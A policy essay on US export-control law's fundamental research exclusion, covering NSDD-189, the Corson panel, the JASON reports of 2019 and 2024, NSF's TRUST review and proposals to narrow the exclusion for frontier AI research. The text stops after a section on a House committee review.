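# Proposals to narrow the fundamental research exclusion for frontier AI, and the case for openness

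## What the exclusion protects and where it came from

The fundamental research exclusion is a rule in US export law that exempts research if the researchers intend to publish the results. US export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods, so an engineer in Ohio who explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in the same office has legally made an export to China. Without an exclusion, a fair amount of ordinary university science could require a government licence. President Reagan set the underlying policy in a 1985 directive, NSDD-189. The Commerce Department applies it through section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Some think tanks, commissions and congressional committees now want the government to narrow the exclusion for artificial intelligence and other sensitive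 fields, while scientific advisers and university associations defend it.

A doctoral student from China, in the US on a student visa, might work in a university computer science lab that is writing a paper on how to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with less computing power. Over a couple of years the student reads the group's source code, watches training runs fail, learns which settings rescue them, and hears the supervisor's guesses about why, much of which will never appear in the paper. The university needs no export licence for any of this, so long as the group is free to publish its results and intends to do so. The student's nationality doesn't change that. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the exclusion generally permits collaboration even with nationals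 of countries of concern. It also doesn't matter that the subject is AI, or that the student may go home after graduating and join a Chinese AI company.

### The export rules in brief

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. Part 734 of the regulations, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, covers every item inside the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. The exceptions include published information, university catalogue courses, and fundamental research.

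The government puts specific items on the Commerce Control List, and exporting one of them may require a licence, depending on where it is going and what the buyer will do with it. Everything else subject to the EAR is classed as EAR99 and usually needs no licence. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign companies, universities and institutes. Exports to anyone on it generally need a licence, often even for EAR99 items.

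For universities, the most important term is the deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS's *Export* (section 734.13) treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese-born researcher who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian. The section covers technology and source code, but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. The deemed export rule does not apply to US permanent residents or to people with protected status, such as refugees. BIS's *Deemed Exports* names universities first among the typical users of deemed export licences, which they apply for when their work falls outside the exclusion.

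### The wording of section 734.8

BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (section 734.8 of the EAR) excludes know-how or code from the regulations if it "arises during, or results from, fundamental research and is intended to be published". BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely with their peers, provided that they have not agreed to any restriction "for proprietary or national security reasons".

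In practice, the exclusion depends mostly on two conditions. The researchers must intend to publish, and they must not have accepted a restriction on doing so.

The intent requirement is easy to meet. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research meant for publication qualifies whether or not a scientific journal ever accepts it. Results count as intended for publication "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" them without restriction. This seems to be why the doctoral student's exposure to unpublished detail causes no trouble. Researchers don't have to publish every failed training run, as long as nobody has promised to keep the runs secret.

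The condition about restrictions is stricter, though BIS allows some exceptions. A university may let a sponsor check a draft for the sponsor's proprietary information, and it may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres may go through their employer's review system. Otherwise, if researchers agree to let someone else decide what they can publish, the exclusion does not cover the work until that agreement ends. BIS's examples of such controls on government-funded projects include a review in which the agency can withhold permission to publish, a ban on showing drafts to non-citizens, and a limit on non-citizens joining the research. A reminder in a grant that export laws exist does not count. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a federal research laboratory in California, likewise advises its staff against letting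 sponsors approve publications or accepting citizenship rules about who may be on the team.

Even when a project meets both conditions, the exclusion protects only the results of the research, not the inputs. If a chip company lends the lab a controlled design under a confidentiality agreement, showing the design to the Chinese student may still need a licence. The exclusion also applies only to technology and software, so it doesn't cover shipping a rack of advanced processors to a partner in Beijing. It can also end partway through a project. If the supervisor decides to keep the best training method back for a start-up, the method is subject to the EAR from then on, and the university's compliance office has to consider the student's access to it.

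Nothing in section 734.8 confines the exclusion to universities or federally funded research. A BIS note refers to "a researcher, institution or company" deciding to restrict results, which implies that a company doing research for open publication can use the exclusion too, though a company that keeps its training methods secret cannot. BIS has also said that a US researcher may work with an institution on the Entity List if the work stays within fundamental research. Information from such research is not subject to the EAR, so, in BIS's view, the Entity List's licensing requirements cannot apply to it. Those requirements can still apply if the researcher sends the partner equipment or anything else that is subject to the EAR.

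### Soviet fears and the Corson panel

The policy behind the rule came out of a late Cold War dispute. US officials believed that the Soviet Union was using American technology to build up its military, and some of them thought that open science was helping. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 *Physics Today* editorial, dates the argument over restraints on scientific communication to a 1976 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. By the early 1980s, congressional hearings, a CIA report and newspapers had covered the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) quotes a 1982 description of high-ranking officials calling for tighter controls on every kind of technology transfer, including journal papers and face-to-face meetings between scientists. Federal agencies had already begun to act on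 the idea.

That year the National Academy of Sciences convened a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation were among the sponsors. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, confirmed that a great deal of US technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but judged universities and open scientific communication to be a minor one.

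The panel then sorted university research into three classes. The great majority should be open, with no restrictions at all. Some work plainly called for secrecy, and the government should classify it. Between these lay a small "gray area" of research that was too sensitive to leave entirely alone and did not warrant classification. The panel set four tests for this gray area, and a technology had to meet all of them:

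- It was developing quickly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For research that passed, the panel suggested modest contract terms. Nationals of designated countries would not take part directly in the government-funded project. The researchers would send manuscripts to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to request changes but could not require them.

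Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the research that produces them, easily meets the first of the Corson report's four tests, because the gap between a paper and a product can be months. It plausibly meets the second. Whether it meets the third is arguable and depends heavily on the particular result. The fourth looks hard to meet, because Chinese laboratories also publish a great deal of AI research. A strict reader of the report could therefore accept the case for a gray area and still conclude that little AI research belongs in it.

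It is also unclear how much the panel's finding about universities proves today. The panel was judging Soviet collection at a time when the Soviet Union sent few students to American laboratories. Today's argument is largely about Chinese researchers who work inside those laboratories for years, and the 1982 evidence cannot establish how much flows through that channel.

### NSDD-189

The White House responded in February 1983 with its *National Security Study Directive on US Technology Transfer Policy* (1983), which ordered a study of that policy and asked for a draft directive. The directive on research followed more than two years later, on 21 September 1985. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as NSDD-189, is two pages long and applies to federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories.

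The directive begins by acknowledging that Eastern Bloc acquisition of US technology was a significant threat, that university research was a "small but significant target" of the effort, and that American science depended on the free exchange of ideas. It repeats the Corson panel's finding that universities were a minor source of leakage, and adds a less often quoted warning that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked together more closely.

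Under the policy, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the mechanism is classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify the work before awarding a grant or contract, and must periodically review its awards. Agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

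So Reagan did not adopt the panel's gray area. An agency worried about a project could only classify it or leave it alone. The directive's defenders value this feature most, and JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, has since argued for keeping it.

The directive's exception for statutes is ambiguous. Export controls rest on statutes, as do the secrecy rules for nuclear information and certain patents, so a broad reading would let the government restrict unclassified research through the export rules without contradicting the directive. The exception could also be read narrowly, as only acknowledging that a president cannot cancel an Act of Congress. People noticed the problem early. The *Physics Today* editorial called the directive a milestone but allowed that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin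 of the Atomic Scientists*, was less enthusiastic. It described the academic community's relief, then pointed to a loophole in the directive and in the cover memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers.

The definition in NSDD-189 also differs from the one now in the EAR. The directive covers "basic and applied research in science and engineering", which it contrasts with proprietary research and with industrial development, design, production and product use. Section 734.8 replaces this contrast with a test of whether the researchers accepted restrictions. The present wording dates from June 2016, when BIS revised several definitions, partly for consistency with the State Department's separate rules on arms exports. BIS's overview page on deemed exports still quotes an older version that includes "basic and applied". The difference matters for AI, where the same experiment can be both applied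 research and product development.

### From 2001 to NSPM-33

NSDD-189 has remained in effect for decades after the Soviet Union's collapse. After the attacks of September 2001, the worry shifted to terrorists, and scientists again asked whether the government would restrict unclassified work. In November 2001 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in a letter that the directive remained in effect while the administration reviewed its export policies. In May 2010 Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, instructed the Defense Department to follow it in its research contracts and grants. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2025 that the framework "has largely persisted".

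The next presidential statement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), had a different emphasis. President Trump issued it in January 2021, in the last full week of his first term, to address the security of government-supported research. In a passage that Mayer Brown quotes, it still endorses "maintaining an open environment to foster research discoveries and innovation", but it treats openness as something to preserve while the government also protects intellectual capital and discourages the misappropriation of research.

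NSPM-33 worked through the terms of federal funding and did not repeal NSDD-189 or amend the EAR. The Biden administration kept NSPM-33 and issued guidance under which agencies collect more information from funded universities and require them to run research security programmes. The National Science Foundation later restricted awards to people and institutions tied to "malign foreign talent recruitment programs", through which foreign governments recruit researchers on terms that US law treats as improper. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes classification and export controls, which restrict information, from research security policy, which looks mainly at researchers' relationships and behaviour. The Chinese doctoral student in the example may face more questions than in 2015, and the supervisor has more forms to fill in, but the paper is no more restricted than it was then.

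### The legal position in December 2026

The text of section 734.8 appears not to have changed since June 2016. BIS's official copy of part 734, current to 17 August 2026, still lists fundamental research as outside the EAR. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) surveys BIS rulemaking from January 2025 to June 2026, including rules on chips, drones, firearms and Syria, and mentions no change to the exclusion.

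Two later rules concern part 734. The larger is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts the supply of computing power from overseas data centres to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That earlier rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), had created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. BIS never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) notes that the control is no longer on the Commerce Control List.

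The changes to part 734 that commentators describe are in section 734.9, which extends US jurisdiction to some foreign-made products of American technology. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, identifies the deleted paragraph as 734.9(l), which covers model weights. Neither Gayed nor the law firm reports any amendment to section 734.8. The other rule would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

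The exclusion has been stable more because of policy than because of any legal obstacle to changing it. NSDD-189 is a presidential directive, and a president can replace it. BIS states at the start of part 734 of the EAR that the part describes how far the agency has chosen to use its statutory authority, not the limits of that authority. On this account, BIS set the scope of the exclusion and could change it.

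### Four ways to narrow it

"Narrowing" here means any change that leaves less research free of control. The proposals fall into four types and differ a good deal in how they would affect the lab with the Chinese doctoral student.

Narrowing **by definition** changes what counts as fundamental research. For example, BIS could confine the exclusion to basic research, restore the old distinction between fundamental research and industrial development, or require publication, where intent to publish is now enough. A paper on cheaper training might well fail a basic-research test, because saving computing power is a practical aim. Such a definition would also affect chemists and materials scientists, who are not the intended targets.

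Narrowing **by subject** keeps the general definition but removes named fields or topics from its protection. The Congressional Research Service includes a mild version among its options for Congress, which could direct agencies to give extra scrutiny to particular fields, such as quantum research. The list would be hard to write, because "artificial intelligence" would cover much of the research in a modern engineering faculty, while a precise technical description may be out of date within a year. If the list did cover training large models, the student's daily work would become subject to the EAR, and whether the university needed a licence would depend on the Commerce Control List.

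The approach that has gone furthest in Congress is narrowing **by partner**, which leaves the research unrestricted but rules out certain collaborators. A bill from September 2025, the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, would bar federal money for fundamental research in collaboration with a "covered entity". Mayer Brown reports that this term includes any Chinese college or university that does research in support of national defence. Because such a law restricts funding, it can leave section 734.8 unchanged. The student might be unaffected, being enrolled at an American university, but the lab could lose its grant over a joint paper with the student's former professor in China. A draft amendment to the 2026 defence authorisation act would have required universities to track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and to report any later work with designated foreign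 entities, but Congress did not enact it.

The last type of narrowing is **limits on publication**, such as a government review before a paper appears or a rule that some results must stay unpublished. Compulsory limits face a First Amendment problem because US courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order forbidding speech before publication, is unconstitutional. Limits that a university accepts as a condition of a grant are legally easier to defend, but they also affect the exclusion. Under the export rules, once the lab agrees that an agency may withhold permission to publish, its results no longer count as intended for publication and lose the exclusion until the agency clears them. One clause in a grant agreement could therefore make the student's ordinary weekly work a series of possible deemed exports, without any change to the EAR.

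## The JASON reports of 2019 and 2024

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across all fields of science, could write a clause like that into any of its grants. It has twice sought advice on the matter from JASON, an independent group of scientists who study technical questions for the government and can read classified material. Ambrose (2020), in *NSF Responds to JASON Research Security Report*, calls its members elite and anonymous, though several evidently run university research groups. JASON supported open research both times, but conceded much more the second time.

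### What NSF asked in 2019

NSF commissioned the first study in early 2019, after security officials and members of Congress complained that China was taking unfair advantage of American research. Two of NSF's six questions bear directly on the exclusion. NSF asked whether the government should control any areas of fundamental research, and how it could do so without losing the benefits of openness.

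While preparing *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), JASON heard from officials at NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, senior people at four universities, and the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities. Intelligence and law enforcement officers also briefed the group. None of the briefers named in the report came from a company.

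NSF wanted a report that academics could read and discuss, so JASON put the details of specific security concerns in a classified appendix. Outside readers therefore can't check part of the evidence, even though JASON itself complained that security officials kept answering professors' questions with "it's classified".

### The argument from research integrity

JASON accepted that some foreign governments, China's above all, were exploiting American openness in ways that broke the norms of science. The group sorted their methods into rewards, deception, coercion and theft. It saw nothing wrong with a foreign university offering a professor a high salary and a prestigious title, since American universities do the same. It objected to contracts that require the professor to keep the arrangement secret, visiting scholars who hide a military affiliation, reviewers who pass on confidential grant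 proposals, and professors who run a second laboratory abroad without their employer's knowledge.

Most of the public evidence for this is anecdotal. Some members had seen foreign scholars in their own groups pass on sensitive information, although it was usually unclear what rules those groups had set. The members also thought some of what security officials called theft was ordinary academic generosity, such as a professor helping a former postdoc start a lab in another country. An outside study of joint papers, one of the few sources of numbers, found 188 scholars in the United States affiliated with foreign military institutions.

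JASON concluded that the scale and scope of the problem "remain poorly defined". Universities and agencies audited disclosures only occasionally, and the NIH's caseload of unreported conflicts was growing because the agency was looking more closely. NSF nonetheless announced in its press release that the study "affirms the scope and scale of the threat", which JASON had not found. The problem could still be large, and JASON thought it was getting worse.

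Much of the misconduct involved hiding something, so JASON proposed that universities treat a failure to disclose foreign money, jobs or contract terms as they already treat fabricating data or plagiarism. Penalties could be as severe as dismissal or a ban on grants. Before starting a foreign collaboration, a researcher would also work through a list of questions, such as who is paying, who controls publication, and whether the terms hide anything from a participant.

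JASON then asked how much harm these measures would do if the intelligence agencies were wrong and there was no substantial threat. It concluded that they would do very little, because honest disclosure is worth having anyway. This is a sensible check, but JASON didn't work through the opposite case. The agencies might have underestimated the threat, and disclosure rules could then be far too weak. Disclosure also does little about a student who declares everything and then lawfully goes home with tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from doing research and isn't in the published paper.

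Finally, JASON argued that the government should not restrict whole fields of research, and used AI as its first example. AI was already used in biology, chemistry, physics, materials science, mechanical engineering and social science, so nobody could say where a controlled field called "AI" would end. People also move between fields, as when a student trained in materials chemistry takes an AI job. Even if the field could be clearly defined, restrictions would shrink the pool of people able to work in the field the government most wanted to advance.

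JASON's expert judgement was that restricting whole fields of research would do more harm than good, but it did not quantify the harms or the benefits. The judgement is plausible for a rule that covers everything called artificial intelligence. The argument is much weaker against a kind of rule JASON didn't consider, one with a measurable trigger such as the amount of computing power used in a training run.

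### Why JASON rejected a middle tier

NSF had also asked what sort of controls might work. An obvious candidate was the label "controlled unclassified information" (CUI), which covers information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to safeguard. The Bush administration created the label in 2008 to replace a jumble of older ones, such as "For Official Use Only", and President Obama issued an order in 2010 meant to standardize its use. If NSF could label sensitive research as CUI, it would have a level of protection between open and classified.

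JASON advised against using the controlled unclassified information (CUI) system to restrict fundamental research. By 2019 the system had grown to 125 categories, including consumer complaints, a survey of pesticide producers and railroad safety analyses. JASON thought CUI worked reasonably well for categories backed by a specific statute, such as medical records or census data. For many of the others, it wrote, "confusion reigns". No category dealt with academic research as such. The closest was "Export Controlled Research", which the official registry described as systematic investigation to establish facts and reach new conclusions, a definition that would cover nearly all research.

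Timing was also a problem. Everyone knows in advance that a medical record will be sensitive, but no one can judge whether a research result is sensitive until someone finds it. JASON argued that to catch sensitive results in time, an agency would have to treat entire areas as "born controlled" and withhold every finding until a reviewer released it. Researchers could hardly work that way and still intend to publish. The group preferred high walls around narrow areas, meaning that the government should classify the few things that need secrecy and leave the rest alone. Reagan made the same choice in NSDD-189 when he left out the Corson panel's gray area.

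JASON observed that the EAR and the State Department's arms export rules "seem to be at odds with the principles of NSDD-189", but it said little more about this apparent conflict and referred readers to an earlier National Research Council report. The clean choice between open and classified research that JASON was defending has never fully existed, even if the directive's exception for statutes covers the export rules. Export control is already a middle tier between the two, and the fundamental research exclusion keeps most university work out of it.

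### NSF's first reply

In March 2020 NSF announced that it agreed with the recommendations, but its reply on NSDD-189 was more guarded. According to Ambrose, the agency said that its governing board had reaffirmed the directive's principles in 2018, but that some data might need protection for "national, military, or economic security purposes". It did not promise that classification would be the only means of protection. When asked, the White House science adviser, Kelvin Droegemeier, said that the government had not decided whether to reaffirm or revise the directive.

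NSF moved faster on disclosure. It clarified that applicants must report all their sources of research support, and it created the post of chief of research security, which went to Rebecca Keiser, one of the officials who had briefed JASON. The latest report from NSF's inspector general mentioned three cases in which the agency had suspended or ended grants over undisclosed foreign affiliations. That is a small number for an agency of NSF's size, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem was, because hardly anyone had been auditing.

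### What changed in 2024

Congress then moved NSF in the direction JASON had warned against. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed NSF to identify research areas that might involve CUI or classified information. The following year's appropriations text required NSF to keep a list of all the open research it funded that was known or suspected to affect foreign military operations. NSF went back to JASON to ask how to draw up such lists.

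JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) advised against relying on lists at all. The group judged that the principles behind unrestricted fundamental research "remain valid" and endorsed its 2019 findings. However, two of its concessions were substantial.

The first was about China. JASON described how the Chinese government was steering civilian research towards military needs under a policy called military–civil fusion, while restricting the flow of information out of the country. In April 2023, for example, a large Chinese academic database cut 1,600 foreign institutions off from some of its contents. JASON found that such policies "may severely limit the benefits" of collaborating with research organisations in China, but offered no new measurement of whether leaks were growing. The finding does not apply to Chinese students at American universities, whom JASON still wanted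 the United States to attract.

The second concession was to accept a gray area between open and classified research. JASON quoted the Corson panel's phrase and said that the country was again discussing limits short of classification for a small band of research. In 2019 it had urged NSF to discourage "intermediate-level boundaries" around research areas. Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, because the earlier one concerned areas and the later one concerns individual projects. In practice, though, JASON was now advising NSF on how to build a very small version of the middle tier it had opposed.

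The tier has two levels. JASON defines research as sensitive if it could feasibly develop into something with a direct and predictable effect on national security. Research is highly sensitive if someone can already show that releasing information about it would have a significant effect of this kind. Sensitive projects keep the exclusion but might need extra training, more frequent reports, better cybersecurity or a change of scope. Highly sensitive projects lose the exclusion and get formal controls, such as limits on who may take part or compulsory approval before researchers publish a paper or release code. JASON expected few NSF projects to be sensitive and even fewer to be highly sensitive, but didn't estimate how many.

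JASON is not entirely consistent about these definitions. Elsewhere in the same report, it applies the "significant, direct, and predictable" standard to sensitive research in general. A grant officer would need firmer definitions, because the line between the two levels determines whether foreign students can keep working without anyone checking the export rules.

### Projects, not fields

JASON based its case against lists partly on the Department of Energy's experience. Experts at the department's 17 national laboratories sort research topics into green, yellow and red, and update the results at least once a year. JASON found that this takes a great deal of work and is feasible mainly because the laboratories already have large security staffs, which NSF lacks. JASON also noticed that researchers could sometimes describe the same project as either robotics or AI, and that only one of those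 descriptions brought extra controls.

A broad field also contains work at very different stages. In quantum sensing, one group may be doing theory while another builds a high-precision clock. JASON thought that the government should usually wait until a technology was fairly mature before protecting it, because early guesses about its uses tend to be wrong. It gave the example of invisibility cloaks, which physicists once hoped to make by bending light around objects, and which would have had obvious military interest. Large cloaks proved unworkable, but the methods developed for them helped produce antennas for 5G phones. If the government had closed off the field early, it might have delayed the antennas and kept paying for the cloaks. One well-chosen example can't settle the matter, and JASON allowed that in rare cases even very early research might need protection.

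### How the screening would work

JASON proposed that NSF screen projects when researchers apply for money:

1. The lead researcher says whether the project could affect national security. If it could, the researcher also states the intended use, how mature the technology is now and will be at the end, and whether it would have a security impact beyond that of technology already in the open literature.
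2. An NSF programme officer makes a separate assessment, whatever the researcher answered, with advice from NSF staff who understand national security.
3. If the project is sensitive and NSF may fund it, the agency, the researcher and the university agree on protections in proportion to the risk. NSF can also turn the project down or refer it to another agency, such as the Defense Department.

The first two steps would come before outside scientists review the proposal.

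Maturity means the technology readiness level, a scale that runs from 1, for exploring basic principles, to 9, for a system in actual use. At levels 1 and 2, applications are mostly speculative. JASON thought national security significance could usually be demonstrated only at around levels 5 and 6, after considerable investment. Even a mature technology matters only if it is good enough for the military use in question. A very precise clock may be no concern if it is too big and uses too much power. NSF should also weigh the civilian benefits, since a sensor that detects weapons tests may also help with earthquakes. It should ask whether the United States is clearly ahead, because if the country is level or behind, controls may only slow its own progress.

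In the first of two invented AI proposals, the lab with the Chinese doctoral student asks for money to find ways to train language models with less computing power. The intended uses are cheaper chatbots and scientific tools. The work starts at about level 2 and should reach level 4, and much of it builds on published methods. Any military benefit would come from AI becoming cheaper in general, so a programme officer would struggle to call the effect direct or predictable. The project would probably pass as non-sensitive, and the student could work on it as before.

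In the second, a group wants to write mountain rescue software that lets several small drones find and follow a moving vehicle while someone is jamming their radio and satellite navigation. The group already has a laboratory version at level 4 and plans outdoor flights that would take it to level 6. Rescue teams rarely face jamming, but armies do, so the military effect is direct and predictable. NSF would probably call this at least sensitive. It might ask the group to drop the vehicle-following or to stay in simulation. If the group wanted to build the full system, NSF could require approval before publication, which would mean losing the exclusion, or send the proposal to the Defense Department. But if Chinese laboratories already had software just as good, that would be a reason against controls, because JASON also asks who is ahead.

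JASON's method easily separates these two projects, which a list of sensitive fields would have treated alike because both are AI. But it may rank them in the wrong order. A rival short of advanced chips might gain far more from more efficient training than from one piece of drone software, and it would gain in every military and commercial use. JASON's test is whether a project leads directly to a particular application, and a general-purpose technology may not, however important it is.

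Readiness levels are also a poor fit for AI. JASON counted on the heavy investment needed to turn a concept into a working technology to act as a natural barrier, but a company that already owns the computers and has a model in training can try a published method almost at once. For the same reason, the three-to-five-year grant cycle, which JASON considered a good starting point for reviews, looks slow. A proposal that NSF cleared in early 2023 might not be reviewed again until 2026 or later, although NSF could change the terms of the grant in the meantime.

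The researcher who answers the first question also has an incentive to say no, since the project might lose its foreign students if the answer is yes. JASON recognised that self-assessment was not enough, so it wanted the programme officer to check the answer. It also admitted that NSF didn't yet have the security expertise to do this across all its programmes and would need several years to build it.

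### The cost of controls

JASON looked at CUI again in 2024 and still found it "a rather blunt and ineffective tool". The CUI rules cover how to store and share information, but they don't help anyone decide which research is dangerous. The basic version permits sharing with foreign entities, a weakness in a system meant to keep research from China. JASON, which disclaimed legal expertise, also doubted whether NSF could apply CUI to results not yet discovered. And a CUI clause in an NSF contract would not apply to identical work in the same laboratory funded by a charity. Where NSF did need controls, JASON preferred terms written for the individual grant.

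The report makes one serious attempt to estimate the cost of controls. The University of Oklahoma had spent about $2 million on a building for CUI experiments and $7 million on a secure office building. JASON estimated that the buildings would cost $1–2 million a year to own, plus $1 million a year for four security and compliance staff. From these figures, it concluded that controls could roughly double the cost of a research programme with a budget of $1–3 million a year.

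That estimate is probably near the top of the range. It assigns all the fixed costs of a secure facility to one programme, although several could share it. The more expensive building was also secure enough for classified work, which is more than CUI requires. The estimate is most relevant to a university that has no such facilities and wants to do one controlled project. Such a university has a strong reason to refuse, and some universities had already told the government that they would not accept grants with CUI conditions.

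JASON also remarked that controls probably won't stop a "peer country" that is determined to get hold of controlled information. It gave no evidence for this, and the same argument would count equally against classification, which JASON supports.

### Where the evidence runs out

Both studies were about research that NSF funds, most of it at universities. In 2024 JASON also set aside economic security and considered only national defence. It listed the commercial development of large language models among the changes since the 1980s, and noted that technology now often flows from civilian companies to the military. But it didn't examine AI companies, including what they publish and what their employees learn from one another. A screening process that starts with a grant proposal cannot cover research for which no one has applied for NSF funding.

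So the reports provide some evidence on whether NSF should restrict a professor's lab, but very little on whether the government should restrict publication by a frontier AI company. Some of their arguments apply to companies too, since AI is just as hard to define in a company as in a university, and openness helps other researchers find mistakes in both. Other arguments don't apply, because a company has no educational mission for controls to damage, and it may already have the security staff and restricted buildings that a university would have to pay for.

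### NSF's review scheme and its state in 2026

NSF adopted part of the advice within three months. Its *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) set out a review with three branches. The first two cover researchers' current foreign positions and funding, and whether the researchers have disclosed them properly. The third draws on the 2024 JASON report and covers whether the project has foreseeable national security implications. A team of five or six, including programme staff and subject experts, makes that assessment, and security specialists from elsewhere in the government can observe.

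NSF departed from JASON's design in two ways. First, it reviews proposals for security risks after outside scientists have judged their merit, whereas JASON wanted sensitive projects identified before then. This leaves NSF with fewer proposals to screen, but by that stage the outside reviewers have already read the sensitive ones. Second, NSF uses a proposal's field to decide whether to screen it, although the outcome of the review depends on the project's details. It planned to start with quantum research in fiscal year 2025 and then move to the other key technology areas in the CHIPS and Science Act, which include AI.

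TRUST was still in use in the second half of 2026. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* says that NSF "may evaluate" work in critical and emerging technologies under the scheme. NSF does not appear to have announced whether it has extended the pilot to AI. The 2024 JASON report recommended full security training only for people in higher-risk areas, but NSF has set a broader requirement. Under its *Important Notice*, senior researchers on NSF proposals have had to certify since December 2025 that they have completed research security training.

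In July 2026 NSF went much further and announced that it would bar the researchers it funds from working on NSF projects with institutions on certain government lists, including many in China. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. According to Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks*, NSF said its existing policies did not deal adequately with the risks. The ban would apply whatever the project's subject, so it would cover a joint paper on earthquakes as well as one on drones. JASON's 2024 doubts about the benefits of working with Chinese institutions lend the ban some support, but the group had recommended weighing each project. NSF planned to introduce the policy during fiscal year 2027, which began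 in October 2026, and GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that it must first go through public comment.

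## Proposals to rewrite the export rules

NSF can set terms only for research it pays for. BIS could affect much more research by changing the export rules, which apply to a laboratory whoever funds it. A researcher who breaks them risks prosecution as well as the loss of a grant. BIS could define fundamental research more narrowly or add AI technology to the Commerce Control List, and various people in Washington have asked for one or both. Either change alone would have fairly little effect on university AI research.

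### Project 2025 and the definition

In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *Mandate for Leadership*, Project 2025's programme for the next Republican president. Its Commerce chapter lists nine priorities for revising the EAR as they apply to "countries of concern", such as China and Russia. One is to tighten the definition of fundamental research, because Heritage believed that authoritarian governments were taking advantage of open American universities by funding work there, sending students and researchers, and recruiting staff. The proposal is a single bullet point that doesn't include a draft definition or identify the research that should lose protection.

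Heritage justified the proposal by arguing that adversaries had used America's open economy and universities to speed up their technology and weapons programmes, and it counted AI among the results. It accepted the Chinese and Russian governments' statements that private organisations must serve the state and the military. It also blamed BIS for loosening the export rules between 2008 and 2016. The chapter has no figures on how much technology left through universities and how much through ordinary sales, so readers can't judge how much a new definition would help.

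Heritage wanted BIS to "revise and/or reverse" the policies of 2008 to 2016. Those could include the definition of fundamental research, since BIS adopted the present wording of section 734.8 in June 2016. But restoring the old text might backfire. It would bring back the contrast with industrial development, which could trouble companies. It would also bring back a passage under which research by university scientists and students normally counted as fundamental, and universities are the institutions Heritage was worried about.

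In *A Roadmap for Export Controls* (National Law Review, 2025), export lawyers at Sheppard Mullin suggested possible ways to tighten the rule. BIS could deny the exclusion to people affiliated with certain foreign universities, or to all nationals of certain countries. Alternatively, the government could let agencies that sponsor research limit access by nationality, or make universities waive the exclusion in their funding agreements. The lawyers thought the First Amendment might restrict how far BIS could go.

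Denying the exclusion by nationality would keep the definition of research but change who may hear about it. The same training run would count as fundamental research when a supervisor explained it to a Canadian student, but as controlled technology when the student was Chinese. Export law already distinguishes between people this way, odd as it sounds, and such a rule would fit Heritage's complaint better than, for example, excluding all applied research. Funding and recruitment are harder to address through a definition, and the disclosure rules that JASON recommended deal with them more directly.

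There was good reason to take the bullet point seriously in April 2025. James Rockas and Robert Burkett, who are both credited with writing the Commerce chapter, had become BIS's deputy under secretary and chief of staff, and the lawyers warned that changes could come fast. Changes on fundamental research have not come fast. The White House science office asked the public in November 2025 how to protect sensitive and dual-use research while "minimizing compliance burdens on researchers", according to Mayer Brown, but it was only gathering views. BIS's big rule of November 2026 was about chips and remote computing. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, so the views of BIS's leadership may not be a very good guide to what BIS will do.

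### The House Foreign Affairs Committee's review

The Republican majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made a longer case in a January 2024 review of BIS, prepared for the chairman, Michael McCaul. Most of the review is about licences and Chinese companies, with a couple of pages on university research. The staff considered NSDD-189 a solution to a 1980s problem and concluded that the Biden administration must reform it. They also concluded that Congress must put "adequate safeguards" on fundamental research, but did not say what those should be.

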